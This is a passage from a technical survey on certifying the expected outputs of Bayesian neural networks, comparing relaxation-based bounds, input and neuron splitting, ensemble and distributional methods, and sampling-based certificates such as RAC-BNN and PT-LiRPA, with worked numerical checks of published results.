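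This explanation does not fit the cut at 5 standard deviations. The first Fashion-MNIST network has about 81,000 weights in its fully connected layers, if no pooling layer comes before them. The cut keeps about 95% of their posterior probability, compared with only 79% for the 1 × 512 MNIST network, where BNN-DP did better. Extending the dual certificate to the remaining 5% would require the bound on the expected difference between the rival and the predicted class to be below about −0.05 instead of 0. That would reduce the radii, but probably not by enough to reverse the result. BNN-DP therefore seems to be the looser method on these networks, but the experiment does not show why.

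BNN-DP took 3.7 seconds on Fashion-MNIST, while the dual method took 319 or 546 seconds, depending on the cut. But every radius in the table is less than a third of one brightness level in an ordinary digital image, so neither method certifies a change that such an image could contain.

### Weight boxes on collision avoidance

Wicker and colleagues measured the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the expected probability of the correct advisory when each input could move by up to 0.125 in either direction. For variational BNNs, the gap averaged 0.08 and ranged from about 0.035 to 0.16. For BNNs trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), it averaged 0.11, but a small proportion of inputs had gaps as large as 0.72. Wicker and colleagues suggest that HMC networks are more uncertain where data are scarce.

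The gap of 0.72 may not be loose at all. If the correct advisory changes somewhere inside T, the expected probability may actually range from close to 0 to close to 1, and even an exact method would return a wide range. A narrow gap is easier to interpret, because the method can't have widened the bounds by more than the gap itself. If the variational figures are right, the weight boxes widened the bounds by at most 0.08 on average.

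These results are doubtful. By the coverage formula given earlier, five boxes with the stated margin contain less than a millionth of the posterior probability, which would make every gap close to 1.

The HMC results don't have this problem, but they imply that the posterior consisted of very few networks. Wicker and colleagues say they used five samples for all the collision-avoidance tests. If HMC supplied N equally weighted networks, five of them leave 1 − 5/N of the probability uncovered, and the gap cannot be smaller than that. The average gap was 0.11, so N must be below 6. The certified prediction must therefore be an average over only five networks, unless the code used more samples than the paper states.

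### Weight boxes on images

For MNIST, Wicker and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer of 128 units. The lower bound for the true class, averaged over 1,000 test images, stayed above 0.5 up to a radius of 0.075. At a radius of 0.25, the average bounds were still strictly between 0 and 1. For unfamiliar images, which showed clothing instead of digits, the average upper bound on the network's confidence stayed below 0.4 up to a radius of 0.06.

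BNN-DP's average radius for a network of the same size was 0.0145, but the two figures are not comparable because Wicker and colleagues trained their network for robustness. Their training method computes worst-case outputs by bound propagation and includes them in the likelihood, so it favours weights that give tight propagated bounds as well as weights that resist attacks.

Robust training made a large difference in the traffic-sign experiment. With ordinary training, the convolutional network of 471,000 parameters reached 98% accuracy, but Wicker and colleagues could not certify any image they tried. With robust training, accuracy fell to 72%, and they certified 53.8% of 250 test images at a radius of 2/255. A misclassified image cannot be certified as correct, so at most about 72% of the images could have been certified. The remaining 18 points include images whose classification can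 change within that radius, as well as images that the relaxation was too loose to certify.

They also certified uncertainty for 398 of 400 images of random noise, meaning that the upper bounds on both classes' expected probabilities were below 0.55. With two classes, each expected probability must then lie between 0.45 and 0.55. The two upper bounds add up to at least 1 plus the posterior mass outside the boxes, so the boxes must have covered at least 90% of the posterior.

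The stated settings cannot provide this coverage. Each traffic-sign box holds at most about 10⁻⁵⁵³ of the posterior, as calculated earlier. The MNIST network has 101,770 weights and biases, and a box extending 2.5 standard deviations on each side of their means holds about 10⁻⁵⁵² of the posterior. Five such boxes cover so little that the lower and upper bounds should be almost exactly 0 and 1 at every radius.

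### A retest of the weight-box code

Batten and colleagues describe the error they found in the code for the 2020 weight-box method. To find the probability of several separate boxes, a program should multiply the factors for the weights within each box, then add the products. The code instead merged the boxes' intervals for each weight, then multiplied the results.

For example, suppose there are two weights. One box contains the networks with both weights below their means, and the other contains those with both above. Each box has probability 0.25, so the correct total is 0.5. The merged intervals cover each weight's whole range, so the code would return 1. It also counts the networks with one weight above its mean and the other below, which are in neither box.

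At the stated settings, the same mistake alone does not explain the bounds published in 2023. In the collision-avoidance study, merging five sampled intervals of 2.5 standard deviations would cover about 99.8% of each weight's distribution. Multiplying over 1,255 weights gives about 0.09, far more than the correct value but far less than the 0.92 that the reported gaps require. For the MNIST network, the result would be about 10⁻⁸⁴.

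After correcting the code, Batten and colleagues tuned the box size by grid search and measured the average lower bound on P_safe. For MNIST networks with one hidden layer, the original method reached 26% with 128 units, 22% with 256 and 10% with 512. Their gradient-guided boxes reached 58%, 51% and 37%.

They then estimated P_safe itself by drawing 50 networks from each posterior and testing each with interval propagation. The certified value was below this estimate for most of the BNNs. The true shortfall may be larger, because interval propagation can fail to verify a safe network.

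### Depth, width and posterior variance

The relaxation analysis predicted that BNN-DP's bounds would lose little tightness with one hidden layer, whatever the posterior variance, and more with each extra layer. The regression results match this prediction. Adams and colleagues plotted each network's posterior uncertainty next to its certified width, and for networks with one hidden layer, BNN-DP's width hardly changes with the uncertainty or the number of units.

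The measured width of the bounds grew by factors of 3.4 and 14 with two layers, and by 30 and 200 with three. This is faster than the earlier estimate for a single layer, in which the slack only doubles from 64 to 256 units. The main boxes also grow as units are added to each layer, and the looser bounds from one layer feed into the next. Differences between the trained posteriors may contribute too.

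The dual method's results depend strongly on posterior variance, as expected, because the method uses extreme weights to set the activation intervals. On Kin8nm, its range was more than three times as wide for one layer of 256 units as for one layer of 512. On the sine task, its range was six times as wide for two layers of 64 units as for two layers of 128. If only network size mattered, the larger network would have had the wider range in both cases.

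In their visual check of two networks, Adams and colleagues found a wider dual range for the shallow one. They similarly attribute this to its higher posterior variance, but it also had 32 times as many units per layer. An experiment could isolate the effect of variance by keeping one network's mean weights fixed and multiplying all its standard deviations by a common factor.

Wicker and colleagues tested weight-box bounds on P_safe using MNIST networks of different sizes. They measured the largest radius at which they could certify a network as safe and the smallest at which they could certify it as unsafe. The gap between these radii grew with depth and width, and most of the growth with depth came from the unsafe radius. At a fixed margin, the coverage formula predicts a much sharper failure than this.

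## Can the range be narrowed while the guarantee stays?

Several refinements narrow the certified range and keep it sound, but each removes only some of the losses. To choose among them, one can shrink the input set T to its centre and recompute the certified range. Splitting T cannot remove the width that remains. If almost none remains, splitting is worth trying.

### Splitting the input set

We can cut T into boxes, compute a certified range for each, and keep the lowest L and the highest U. The result is sound because every input lies in one of the boxes. Cutting T reduces the loss from minimising each network separately and the loss from curvature in the first layer. In the earlier example of two units whose mean activations cancel, the certified range for x in [−1, 1] was [−0.184, 0.184], although the expected output is always 0. Cutting T at 0 takes twice the computation and narrows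 the range to about [−0.047, 0.047], which is about a quarter of the original width.

With more inputs, the position of the cuts matters. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, choose the cuts with a regression tree, a model that divides the input space into boxes to predict a value. They sample inputs, favouring those whose outputs fall near the safety boundary, fit the tree, and verify each box with linear bound propagation. On networks with fixed weights and Gaussian inputs, the method is up to ten times as fast as basic subdivision. The samples only decide where to cut, so an unlucky sample can slow the method but cannot make the result wrong. For a BNN, rough estimates of m(x) at sampled inputs could guide the cuts in the same way, while a sound method bounds each box.

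Their benchmarks include aircraft collision avoidance and a rocket lander, which have few inputs. Images have so many inputs that the number of boxes soon becomes unmanageable. Splitting T probably wouldn't help the deepest regression BNNs in the BNN-DP tests either. Each input could move by only 0.0005, so most of the looseness must come from later layers.

### Branching on neurons

Many verifiers for fixed-weight networks split neurons instead of inputs. If the input to a ReLU can have either sign, the verifier treats the two signs as separate cases, and the ReLU is linear in each. The verifier bounds the output in both cases, drops any case it has proved safe, and splits another neuron in the rest. This procedure, called branch and bound, eventually gives a definite answer because a ReLU network has finitely many cases, but the number of cases can double with each neuron split.

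The choice of neuron largely determines the running time. When a proof fails, Li and colleagues use the spurious counterexamples described earlier to choose the neuron. If the real network is safe at the input where the linear lower bound is smallest, they estimate how much each neuron's relaxation contributed to the false alarm and split the neuron that contributed most. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with fixed weights, this reduced both the number of cases and the running time.

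Branch and bound does not carry over directly to a BNN. At the same input, a pre-activation is positive in some networks in the posterior and negative in others, so splitting on its sign divides the posterior rather than T. Both cases contribute to the average, so the method must add their contributions, weighted by probability, and cannot discard either case.

Regression with one hidden layer is an exception, because the earlier formula with g gives m(x) explicitly, with no random quantities. A verifier can split the problem by whether the mean pre-activation μᵢ(x) is above or below some value, and drop the cases it has proved safe. When the input is an image, one such split can halve the range of μᵢ, while splitting the range of a single pixel would hardly change it. Because g is curved, the bounds approach the true range as the splitting continues but may never reach it.

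Deeper networks need cells in activation space, as in BNN-DP. The loss there is the slack averaged over the activations, so the best cell to cut is one that is both likely and loosely bounded. In the earlier two-layer example, the first pre-activation had mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the second unit's mean activation bent upwards around z = 5. The true expected output was 0.050, and the upper bound from a single main box, [0, 6], was 0.55. Cutting this box at its midpoint, 3, lowers the bound to 0.16, while cutting it at 4 instead, between the most likely activations and the bend, lowers it to 0.11. If we cut one cell at a time, each cut adds only one cell.

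In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) solve a similar problem for fixed weights and random inputs, where the probabilities of the cases also add up. They always split the case whose upper and lower probability bounds are furthest apart. To choose which neuron to split on, they compute the probability that the linear bounds leave its sign undecided, which indicates how loose the bounds would remain after the split. They prove that the method is sound and complete for ReLU networks, and it outperformed earlier methods on problems with a medium or large number of inputs. A BNN version would also have to bound products of random weights and activations.

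Adams and colleagues rarely used more than two regions per hidden layer, so their main tables do not show how far extra regions would have narrowed the very wide ranges for the largest regression networks.

### Better lines around the activation functions

Tighter affine bounds reduce the curvature loss without creating more cases. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, pick any slope a for the line above an activation function f on [l, u], then shift the line up by

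b(a) = max { f(u′) − a u′ : u′ in [l, u] }.

The line a u′ + b(a) stays on or above f for every slope a, so gradient descent can search for the slopes that give the tightest bound on the network's output. For the mean activation g(x, 1) on [−1, 1], a slope of 0.5 gives b = 0.583, and the line is the chord. A slope of 0.3 gives b = 0.783. This second line is looser everywhere except at x = 1, but it may still give a tighter bound on the output if the slopes of other units' lines cancel its slope.

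Kern and colleagues verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods on networks with fixed weights. Their approach could also help BNNs with activation functions such as GELU. The mean activation in these BNNs is not convex, so a tangent may not be a valid lower bound, but a line shifted down far enough always is. The standard deviation of the pre-activation also varies with x and would need its own bound.

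Bounding each unit with its own lines cannot remove the looseness that arises when units cancel each other. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* bounds a few selected neurons jointly and uses separate lines for the rest. On fully connected MNIST networks with fixed weights, this method solved 49% more queries than the standard version of the same verifier, in 17% less time. In a BNN, the joint bounds would apply to mean activations. Two units whose incoming weights have the same means and variances have equal mean activations at every input, even though their activations differ in almost every sampled network.

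### An ensemble as one wide network

If the posterior is a finite list of N networks, the average of their outputs is an ordinary network. Its first layer stacks the members' first layers, which all receive the same x. Its later layers keep the members separate, and an added final layer multiplies each member's output by 1/N and sums the results. Any verifier for networks with fixed weights can therefore bound the average over T.

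This removes the loss from letting each network have its own worst input, since the combined network has only one input.

A classifier applies a softmax to each member's logits before the averaging layer. With two classes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid of the member's logit difference, and Kern and colleagues give an exact formula for the shift b in this case. With more classes, the verifier needs sound bounds on the full softmax.

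The computation required grows faster than the network. A combined network of 100 members, each with two hidden layers of 512 units, has 26 million weights between the hidden layers. A program that ignores the separation between members would store 2.6 billion, nearly all of them zero. Branch and bound also becomes less effective, because each neuron's effect on the average is divided by 100. If every member needs one split, the combined problem can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, though many are impossible because the members share an input.

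None of the certificates for the expected output described earlier came from running branch and bound on the combined network.

We can draw 100 networks from a Gaussian posterior and certify their average output. The certificate is sound for a program that stores these networks and uses them for every prediction. It does not bound the Gaussian average m(x) with certainty, because any finite list of networks has probability zero under a Gaussian.

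The two averages can differ considerably over T. In the earlier linear model with 784 pixels, whose weights have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the Gaussian average is 0 at every input. In an ensemble of 100 networks, the averaged weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, so the worst input shifts the ensemble's output by about 0.16. An exact verifier would return a range of about [−0.16, 0.16] for the ensemble.

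Averaged over all possible draws, the ensemble's maximum over T is at least B, because the worst input can differ from draw to draw. A particular ensemble can still have a maximum below B. Sampling theory can bound the difference with a stated confidence, but the bound must hold for all inputs in T at once, because the verifier picks the worst input after the networks have been drawn.

### The whole output distribution

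Some methods compute or approximate the full distribution of a network's output instead of bounding its mean. Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, do this exactly for one layer of ReLU units with random weights, followed by a linear output layer with fixed weights. The characteristic function of a random variable X is E[exp(itX)], where i is the imaginary unit and t any real number, and it determines the distribution completely. A ReLU collects all the probability below zero at the point 0, so for a pre-activation z the characteristic function after the ReLU is

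P(z < 0) + E[ exp(itz) 1(z ≥ 0) ],

which has a closed form for Gaussian weights. The units are independent at a fixed input, so multiplying their characteristic functions, with t scaled by each output weight, gives that of the output. An inverse Fourier transform then recovers the probability density.

For regression this doesn't improve m(x), because the formula for g already gives it exactly. Thompson and colleagues found that moment matching also gets the mean right but is inaccurate in the tails. For classification the full distribution matters, because the expected softmax depends on all of it. With two classes, we could compute the density of the logit difference and integrate the sigmoid against it, which would avoid the looseness caused by dividing the logits into cells.

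However, the calculation holds at only one input. One way to extend it to T is to find a number K such that m changes by at most K times the distance between any two inputs. Over T, m then differs from its value at the centre by at most K times the radius of T. The resulting range is often wider than the one from affine bounds. For the single unit with x in [−1, 1], the mean activation is 0.399 at the centre and its slope is at most 0.841, which gives [−0.442, 1.240], compared with [−0.101, 1.083] from the tangent and chord. A sound certificate would also need a bound on the numerical error of the Fourier transform.

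Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, treat fixed weights and random inputs. They compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on F(y), the probability that the output is at most y, and prove that these bounds converge to F. If the output lies in [a, b], its mean is

b − ∫ₐᵇ F(y) dy,

so bounds on F also bound the mean. The method covers a whole box of inputs, but it averages over them according to their distribution, which says nothing about the worst input in the box. It could bound the expected output of a BNN at one x if only the first layer were random and its weights truncated, because the later layers would then form a fixed network with random inputs. The number of linear pieces grows exponentially with the number of those inputs and with depth. Kofnov and colleagues tested the method on three small datasets,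 Iris, Wine and Diabetes.

*Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*, whose bound on the Wasserstein distance was described earlier, handles random weights in every layer, including trained Gaussian posteriors. At a fixed input, Adams, Patanè and colleagues replace the Gaussian distribution of the first pre-activations with a finite set of points, each weighted by the probability of the region nearest to it. They pass the points through the ReLU, and the random weights of the next layer turn each point into a Gaussian, which gives a mixture of Gaussians. They then merge similar components and repeat the procedure. At each layer, they add the errors from discretising and merging to the error so far, then multiply the total by a bound on how much that layer can stretch distances.

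Unlike a random ensemble, this provides a proven distance between the finite approximation and the Gaussian posterior. The resulting interval for the mean can still be loose. Suppose we replace a standard Gaussian pre-activation with the points −0.798 and 0.798, each with probability one half. The average after the ReLU is 0.399, which happens to equal the true mean. But the proven error is 0.60, so the certified interval is [−0.20, 1.00]. Using more points reduces the error, but in the worst case the computation required grows exponentially with the number of units in a layer. Adams, Patanè and colleagues report that most of the variance usually lies in a few neurons, so many of the others need only one point.

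The guarantee covers any finite set of inputs, but not a whole box. The stretching factors can extend it to T, but they make the interval much wider. If each of three layers can double distances, m can change by up to eight times the distance between two inputs. Changing each of 784 pixels by 0.025 moves the input a distance of 0.7, so the interval grows by 5.6 on each side.

Later work has developed the discretisation step for other uses. *discretize_distributions* (2025) is a Python tool that replaces Gaussian mixtures with finite sets of points and certifies the error. *Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Mixture Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) uses the same approach to predict the state of a controlled system, with time steps taking the place of layers.

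### Training for tight bounds

We can train a BNN that is easier to bound instead of improving the bounds for a given one. The robust training of Wicker and colleagues, described earlier, is the clearest demonstration on BNNs. It lowered accuracy on traffic signs by 26 percentage points. The doubts about coverage apply to the certificates it made possible, but not to the drop in accuracy.

The formula for interval propagation through two linear layers suggests one reason why training for tight intervals lowers accuracy. The intervals are exact only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, so that no terms cancel. Such training therefore discourages a network from computing differences between hidden units, which many tasks require.

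Another option is to reduce the posterior variance. In the two-weight network, with a box whose margin is 3 standard deviations, dividing both standard deviations by ten narrows the output interval from [−4, 20] to about [0.6, 3.0]. But it also reduces the standard deviation of the networks' outputs at x = 1 from 1.11 to 0.11. The certificate improves because the BNN represents much less uncertainty, which may no longer match the uncertainty that remains given the data. BNN-DP gives the exact range for this network before and after the change, so reducing the variance would not make its bounds more accurate.

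Adams and colleagues mention that Lechner and colleagues (2021) truncate the posterior to build a BNN that is safe by design. Truncation changes the model, so the certificate applies to the truncated BNN rather than the original.

The training objective can also include the bound. Adams, Patanè and colleagues show that their error bound is differentiable almost everywhere in the means and variances of the weights. They minimise a weighted sum of this bound and the distance to a chosen Gaussian process to find a prior that behaves as intended. A penalty on the certified width over T could work the same way, with its coefficient setting the balance between tightness and fit to the data.

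A more drastic choice is to make only the last linear layer random. Thompson and colleagues describe such models, called variational Bayesian last layers, in which a deep network with fixed weights computes the features. In regression, the expected output then equals the output of an ordinary network with the mean weights in its last layer. A fixed-weight verifier can therefore certify the expected output under the full Gaussian posterior, with no sampling, truncation or loss from averaging. However, the model captures no uncertainty about the features, and Thompson and colleagues argue that it cannot properly predict uncertainty where data are sparse.

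## What do sampling methods certify instead?

A sampling method runs the network on randomly drawn cases and estimates an average from the results. It needs no relaxation, so its interval can be as narrow as the user likes. But the quantity it estimates may not describe the worst input in T. Both points apply to RAC-BNN, the method proposed in *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*. Zhang and colleagues criticise relaxation methods as conservative and compare RAC-BNN with BNN-DP.

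RAC-BNN treats the input as random too, for example by adding random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel. It draws inputs and weight vectors, runs the sampled networks on the sampled inputs, and scores each output. In classification, the score is the highest probability among the wrong classes minus the probability of the correct class. It ranges from −1 for a confident correct answer to 1 for a confident mistake, and a positive score means the network misclassifies the image.

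The method then estimates the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average score over the worst fraction α of outcomes. This is the ordinary average when α = 1 and the average over the worst quarter when α = 0.25.

RAC-BNN also draws a region around the sampled outputs by recording the furthest output in each of several fixed directions. For two class probabilities and 16 directions, 665 samples are enough to say, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of outcomes lie outside the region. The preprint of *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* calls this a sound approximation. The abstract of the 2025 conference version instead says "probabilistically sound", which is more accurate.

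### From samples to a bound

The bound on CVaR has two steps. The first bounds the Wasserstein distance between the sampled scores and their true distribution, with confidence 1 − β. The second uses the fact that moving probability by a total distance W can change the average of the worst fraction α by at most W/α. If the outcomes have k dimensions and their range has diameter ρ, the printed bound on the distance for N samples is

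ρ ( C N^(−1/k) + √k · √(2 ln(1/β)) · N^(−1/2) ),

where C = √k · 2^((k−2)/2) · ( 1/(1 − 2^(1−k/2)) + 2 ).

The score is a single number, so k = 1 and the formula gives C ≈ −0.293. This cannot be right, because the term with C is supposed to bound an average distance, which is never negative. Zhang and colleagues took the formula from *High-Confidence Data-Driven Ambiguity Sets for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (Boskos, Cortés and Martínez, 2021), which proves it for this distance only in three or more dimensions.

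The mistake is harmless. Changing the sign inside C to make it positive gives 3.12, which exactly reproduces the published sample size of 2,520 for MNIST. A correct argument for one dimension shows that fewer samples are enough. The average distance is at most ρ/(2√N), and McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a function of many independent samples strays from its average, adds ρ√(ln(1/β)/(2N)). For scores between −1 and 1, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, 1,189 samples are enough.

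The table gives the published sample sizes for 95% confidence.

| Task | Margin | All outcomes | Worst half | Worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±0.1 | 2,520 | 9,835 | 38,844 |
| MNIST | ±0.05 | 9,835 | 38,844 | 154,379 |
| Kin8nm | ±0.1 | 17,648 | 69,923 | 278,354 |
| Kin8nm | ±0.05 | 69,923 | 278,354 | 1,110,733 |

Halving either the margin or α requires about four times as many samples. The preprint's text describes the sample size as inversely proportional to both, but then halving either one would only double the number of samples.

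For small α, a direct bound on CVaR needs fewer samples than one based on the Wasserstein distance. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives a direct bound whose sample size grows as 1/α instead of 1/α². To bound the worst quarter of MNIST scores from above within 0.1, it needs about 30,000 samples, not much below the 38,844 in the table. For the worst 1%, it needs about 760,000, compared with 24 million for RAC-BNN.

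All these sample sizes assume independent outcomes. Zhang and colleagues write the outcomes as f(xᵢ, wⱼ), which suggests that they run every sampled network on every sampled input. Fifty inputs and fifty networks give 2,500 outcomes, but these amount to only about fifty independent values if the score depends almost entirely on the weights. The margin for the average is then about 0.38 instead of 0.054. Drawing a new input and a new network for each outcome avoids this problem.

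### The comparison with BNN-DP

Zhang and colleagues compared the widths of the two methods' intervals for the average over all outcomes. The RAC-BNN interval is twice as wide as the margin, so its width is 0.2 or 0.1 here.

| Task | BNN-DP, width | BNN-DP, time | RAC-BNN, time for width 0.2 | RAC-BNN, time for width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, one input | 0.065 | 6.1 s | 0.8 s | 1.6 s |
| Kin8nm | 0.137 | 7.9 s | 1.0 s | 1.9 s |
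| MNIST | 1.572 | 25.0 s | 1.1 s | 4.1 s |

The MNIST result supports the criticism of relaxation. An interval of width 1.572 excludes little more than a fifth of the possible scores. But part of that width may be real variation over T. Zhang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.1 per pixel in their other MNIST tests. If they used the same limit here, the limit was about seven times the average radius certified for shallow MNIST networks in the BNN-DP paper.

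RAC-BNN's user chooses the width in advance and draws enough samples to reach it, so the widths do not show that it is a tighter method for the same problem. Zhang and colleagues report a 93.6% improvement in tightness on MNIST, where the width falls from 1.572 to 0.1. About 960,000 samples would reduce the width to 0.01 and raise the improvement to 99.4%, without making the network any more robust.

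More importantly, BNN-DP's interval must contain the whole true range, while RAC-BNN's contains one number, the average over random inputs. The width of RAC-BNN's interval is only the sampling error in that average. On the sine task, BNN-DP's interval is still narrower, even though it covers every input.

RAC-BNN's interval can also miss the true average, with probability up to 5% at the usual setting. This is a smaller drawback, because raising the confidence level takes few extra samples.

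### Easy averages and hard worst cases

Estimating an average takes relatively few samples. Hoeffding's inequality extends the sample-size formula given earlier from proportions to scores in an interval of length R. For confidence 1 − β and a margin of H, N ≥ R² ln(2/β)/(2H²) samples are enough. With R = 2, H = 0.05 and β = 0.05, this is 2,952 samples, less than a third of the number RAC-BNN uses. Reducing the probability of error from 5% to one in a million takes only 3.9 times as many. The sample size does not depend on the number of pixels, weights or layers.

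Sampling inputs at random can miss the worst one. Suppose a BNN's output is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with mean weights of 0.2 or −0.2, and each pixel may move by up to 0.025. Moving every pixel in the harmful direction changes the expected output by 3.92. If the pixels move independently and uniformly at random, the change has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.08. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a random image reaches half the worst change is below 10⁻⁴². Averaging over sampled images would correctly give a change near 0, but the full range of possible changes is [−3.92, 3.92]. Affine bounds give this range directly because the expected output is affine in the pixels.

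Cardelli and colleagues objected to sampling inputs in safety-critical uses, noting that adversarial examples often occupy a negligible part of the input space.

Taking the largest sampled value instead of the average does not help much. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) bounds how close the most extreme output from n random inputs comes to the true extreme. The bound uses the Lipschitz constant K, the fastest rate at which the output can change with the input. The error is at most Δ once a sample falls within distance Δ/K of the worst input, so n depends on the volume of a ball with that radius. In a two-dimensional box with sides of length 1, a radius of 0.1 requires 96 samples for 95% confidence. With 784 dimensions, even a radius of 1 requires more than 10⁶⁵³. These figures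 are optimistic because they assume that the whole ball lies inside the box, but most of it lies outside if the worst input is at a corner.

### What an average hides

Zhang and colleagues' second objection is that a good average can hide bad outcomes. It applies to every method that certifies the expected output. On Fashion-MNIST with pixel noise of up to 0.1, the average score was −0.191 over all outcomes, +0.443 over the worst half and +0.885 over the worst quarter, each within 0.1, so the better half averaged about −0.83. Because no score exceeds 1, most outcomes in the worst quarter must be misclassifications for their average to reach 0.885. Even if the true average is 0.1 lower, at least 19% of all combinations of network and image are misclassified. On MNIST with the same noise limit, the worst quarter averaged −0.999, as good as the rest.

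On Fashion-MNIST, the CVaR shows that the BNN often makes confident mistakes under random noise. The average is negative, which on its own might suggest that the BNN is robust.

RAC-BNN does not show whether these mistakes affect the BNN's decisions. Suppose there are two classes, and a quarter of the outcomes give the correct class probability 0.05 while the rest give it 0.95. The average score is −0.45 and the worst quarter averages +0.9. If every network misclassifies the same quarter of the images, the BNN misclassifies those images too. But if a different quarter of the networks fails on each image, the average probability of the correct class is 0.725 for every image, and every decision is right. RAC-BNN returns the same numbers in both cases because it pools inputs and networks before finding the worst outcomes. Averaging over the networks at each input, then taking the worst quarter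 of inputs, would distinguish the two cases.

With more than two classes, the average score can be misleading even at a single input. Suppose every network gives the correct class probability 0.4, half give 0.6 to one wrong class, and the other half give 0.6 to a different wrong class. Every score is +0.2, but the averaged probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the BNN predicts the correct class.

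A CVaR certificate is useful when each sampled network may act on its own, or when individual failures matter even if the averaged decision is correct. But it depends on the distribution chosen for the inputs. An attack that random noise would produce once in 10⁴² draws has no noticeable effect on the average over the worst quarter of draws, or even the worst millionth.

### Sampling only the weights

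Sampling the weights works well because the average over them is an ordinary expectation. The difficulty with worst cases comes from sampling the inputs.

A few dozen sampled networks are often enough to decide the class at a single input. In *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, Denoodt and Hess (2026) draw networks one at a time and stop as soon as the lower bound for one class exceeds the upper bounds for all the others. A Hoeffding interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, so checking it repeatedly and stopping based on the result raises the chance of error. Denoodt and Hess instead use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all hold simultaneously with probability at least 95%.

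They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using an image classifier with a Gaussian posterior over all its weights. The method used an average of 48.6 networks per image and reached a guaranteed decision for 89.9% of 1,000 test images before the limit of 200 networks. All these decisions agreed with a separate average over 1,000 networks. The guarantee covers only the image itself, not its neighbours.

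Cardelli and colleagues estimate probabilistic robustness by verifying each sampled network over all of T. With the error and the probability of failure both set to 0.075, they need at most 292 networks, and at most 181 if the probability is clearly above 0.9. The verifier limits the scale. The tests with formal verification used a network that distinguishes ones from sevens and let only a small part of each image vary. For a traffic-sign network with over four million weights, they replaced the verifier with gradient attacks. The statistical guarantee then applies to the probability that these particular attacks succeed, and a stronger attack might succeed more often.

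The same division of labour can certify the expected output. Draw N independent networks, and let M be the lowest value over T of their average softmax probability for the correct class. Then, with confidence 1 − δ,

A ≥ M − √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) ).

The proof takes two steps. As with the ensembles described earlier, the mean of M over all draws is at most A. Replacing one of the N networks changes M by at most 1/N, so, by McDiarmid's inequality, M exceeds its mean by more than the square-root term with probability at most δ.

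With 95% confidence, the correction is 0.12 for 100 networks and 0.04 for 1,000, regardless of the number of pixels or weights. The result covers every input in T and the full Gaussian posterior, with no truncation or weight boxes. A verifier must still compute M or a sound lower bound on it, so the relaxation loss for networks with fixed weights remains. The verifier can treat the ensemble as one wide network, as described earlier. M tends to fall below A, but by less as N grows.

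### Sampled ranges inside a relaxation

Marzari and colleagues combine sampling with relaxation differently, for networks with fixed weights. Their method, PT-LiRPA, narrows the pre-activation ranges used in linear bound propagation. It runs random inputs through the network, records the smallest and largest value at each unit, and draws the lines around the ReLU over this narrower range.

They give two guarantees. Under the weaker one, the final bound holds, with a chosen confidence, for at least a fraction R of the inputs in T. For a single unit with R = 0.999, their formula gives 99% confidence with 4,603 samples, but it covers only one end of a range. For both ends together, that many samples give about 94% confidence, and 99% requires about 6,600. In either case, the inputs not covered by the guarantee could include every adversarial example.

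The stronger guarantee covers any input in T. It comes from widening each sampled range using extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the most extreme samples to values that no sample reached. This requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail, and in high dimensions the extrapolation must extend far beyond the sampled values. For a first-layer unit whose 784 weights all have the same size, 350,000 random images would typically cover only about a tenth of the true range.

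In a small example with two inputs, Marzari and colleagues apply the extrapolation directly to the output. The estimated maximum is 18.83, slightly below the true maximum of 18.89. They therefore use the estimates only for the ranges inside the network and compute the output range by linear propagation. This gives [−34.9, 24.3], compared with [−42, 24.3] from the standard linear method and a true range of about [−33.0, 18.9].

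On seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, PT-LiRPA used 350,000 samples at a stated confidence of 99% and certified radii 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as those of the standard linear method. In a separate check on one image, its intervals for all ten outputs of an MNIST network contained the exact intervals.

The dual method for BNNs might benefit from the same idea, since much of its looseness comes from wide activation intervals. Sampling weights and inputs together would give much shorter intervals, and the user would not need to truncate the posterior. The certificate would then depend on the tail assumption holding at every unit in the network.
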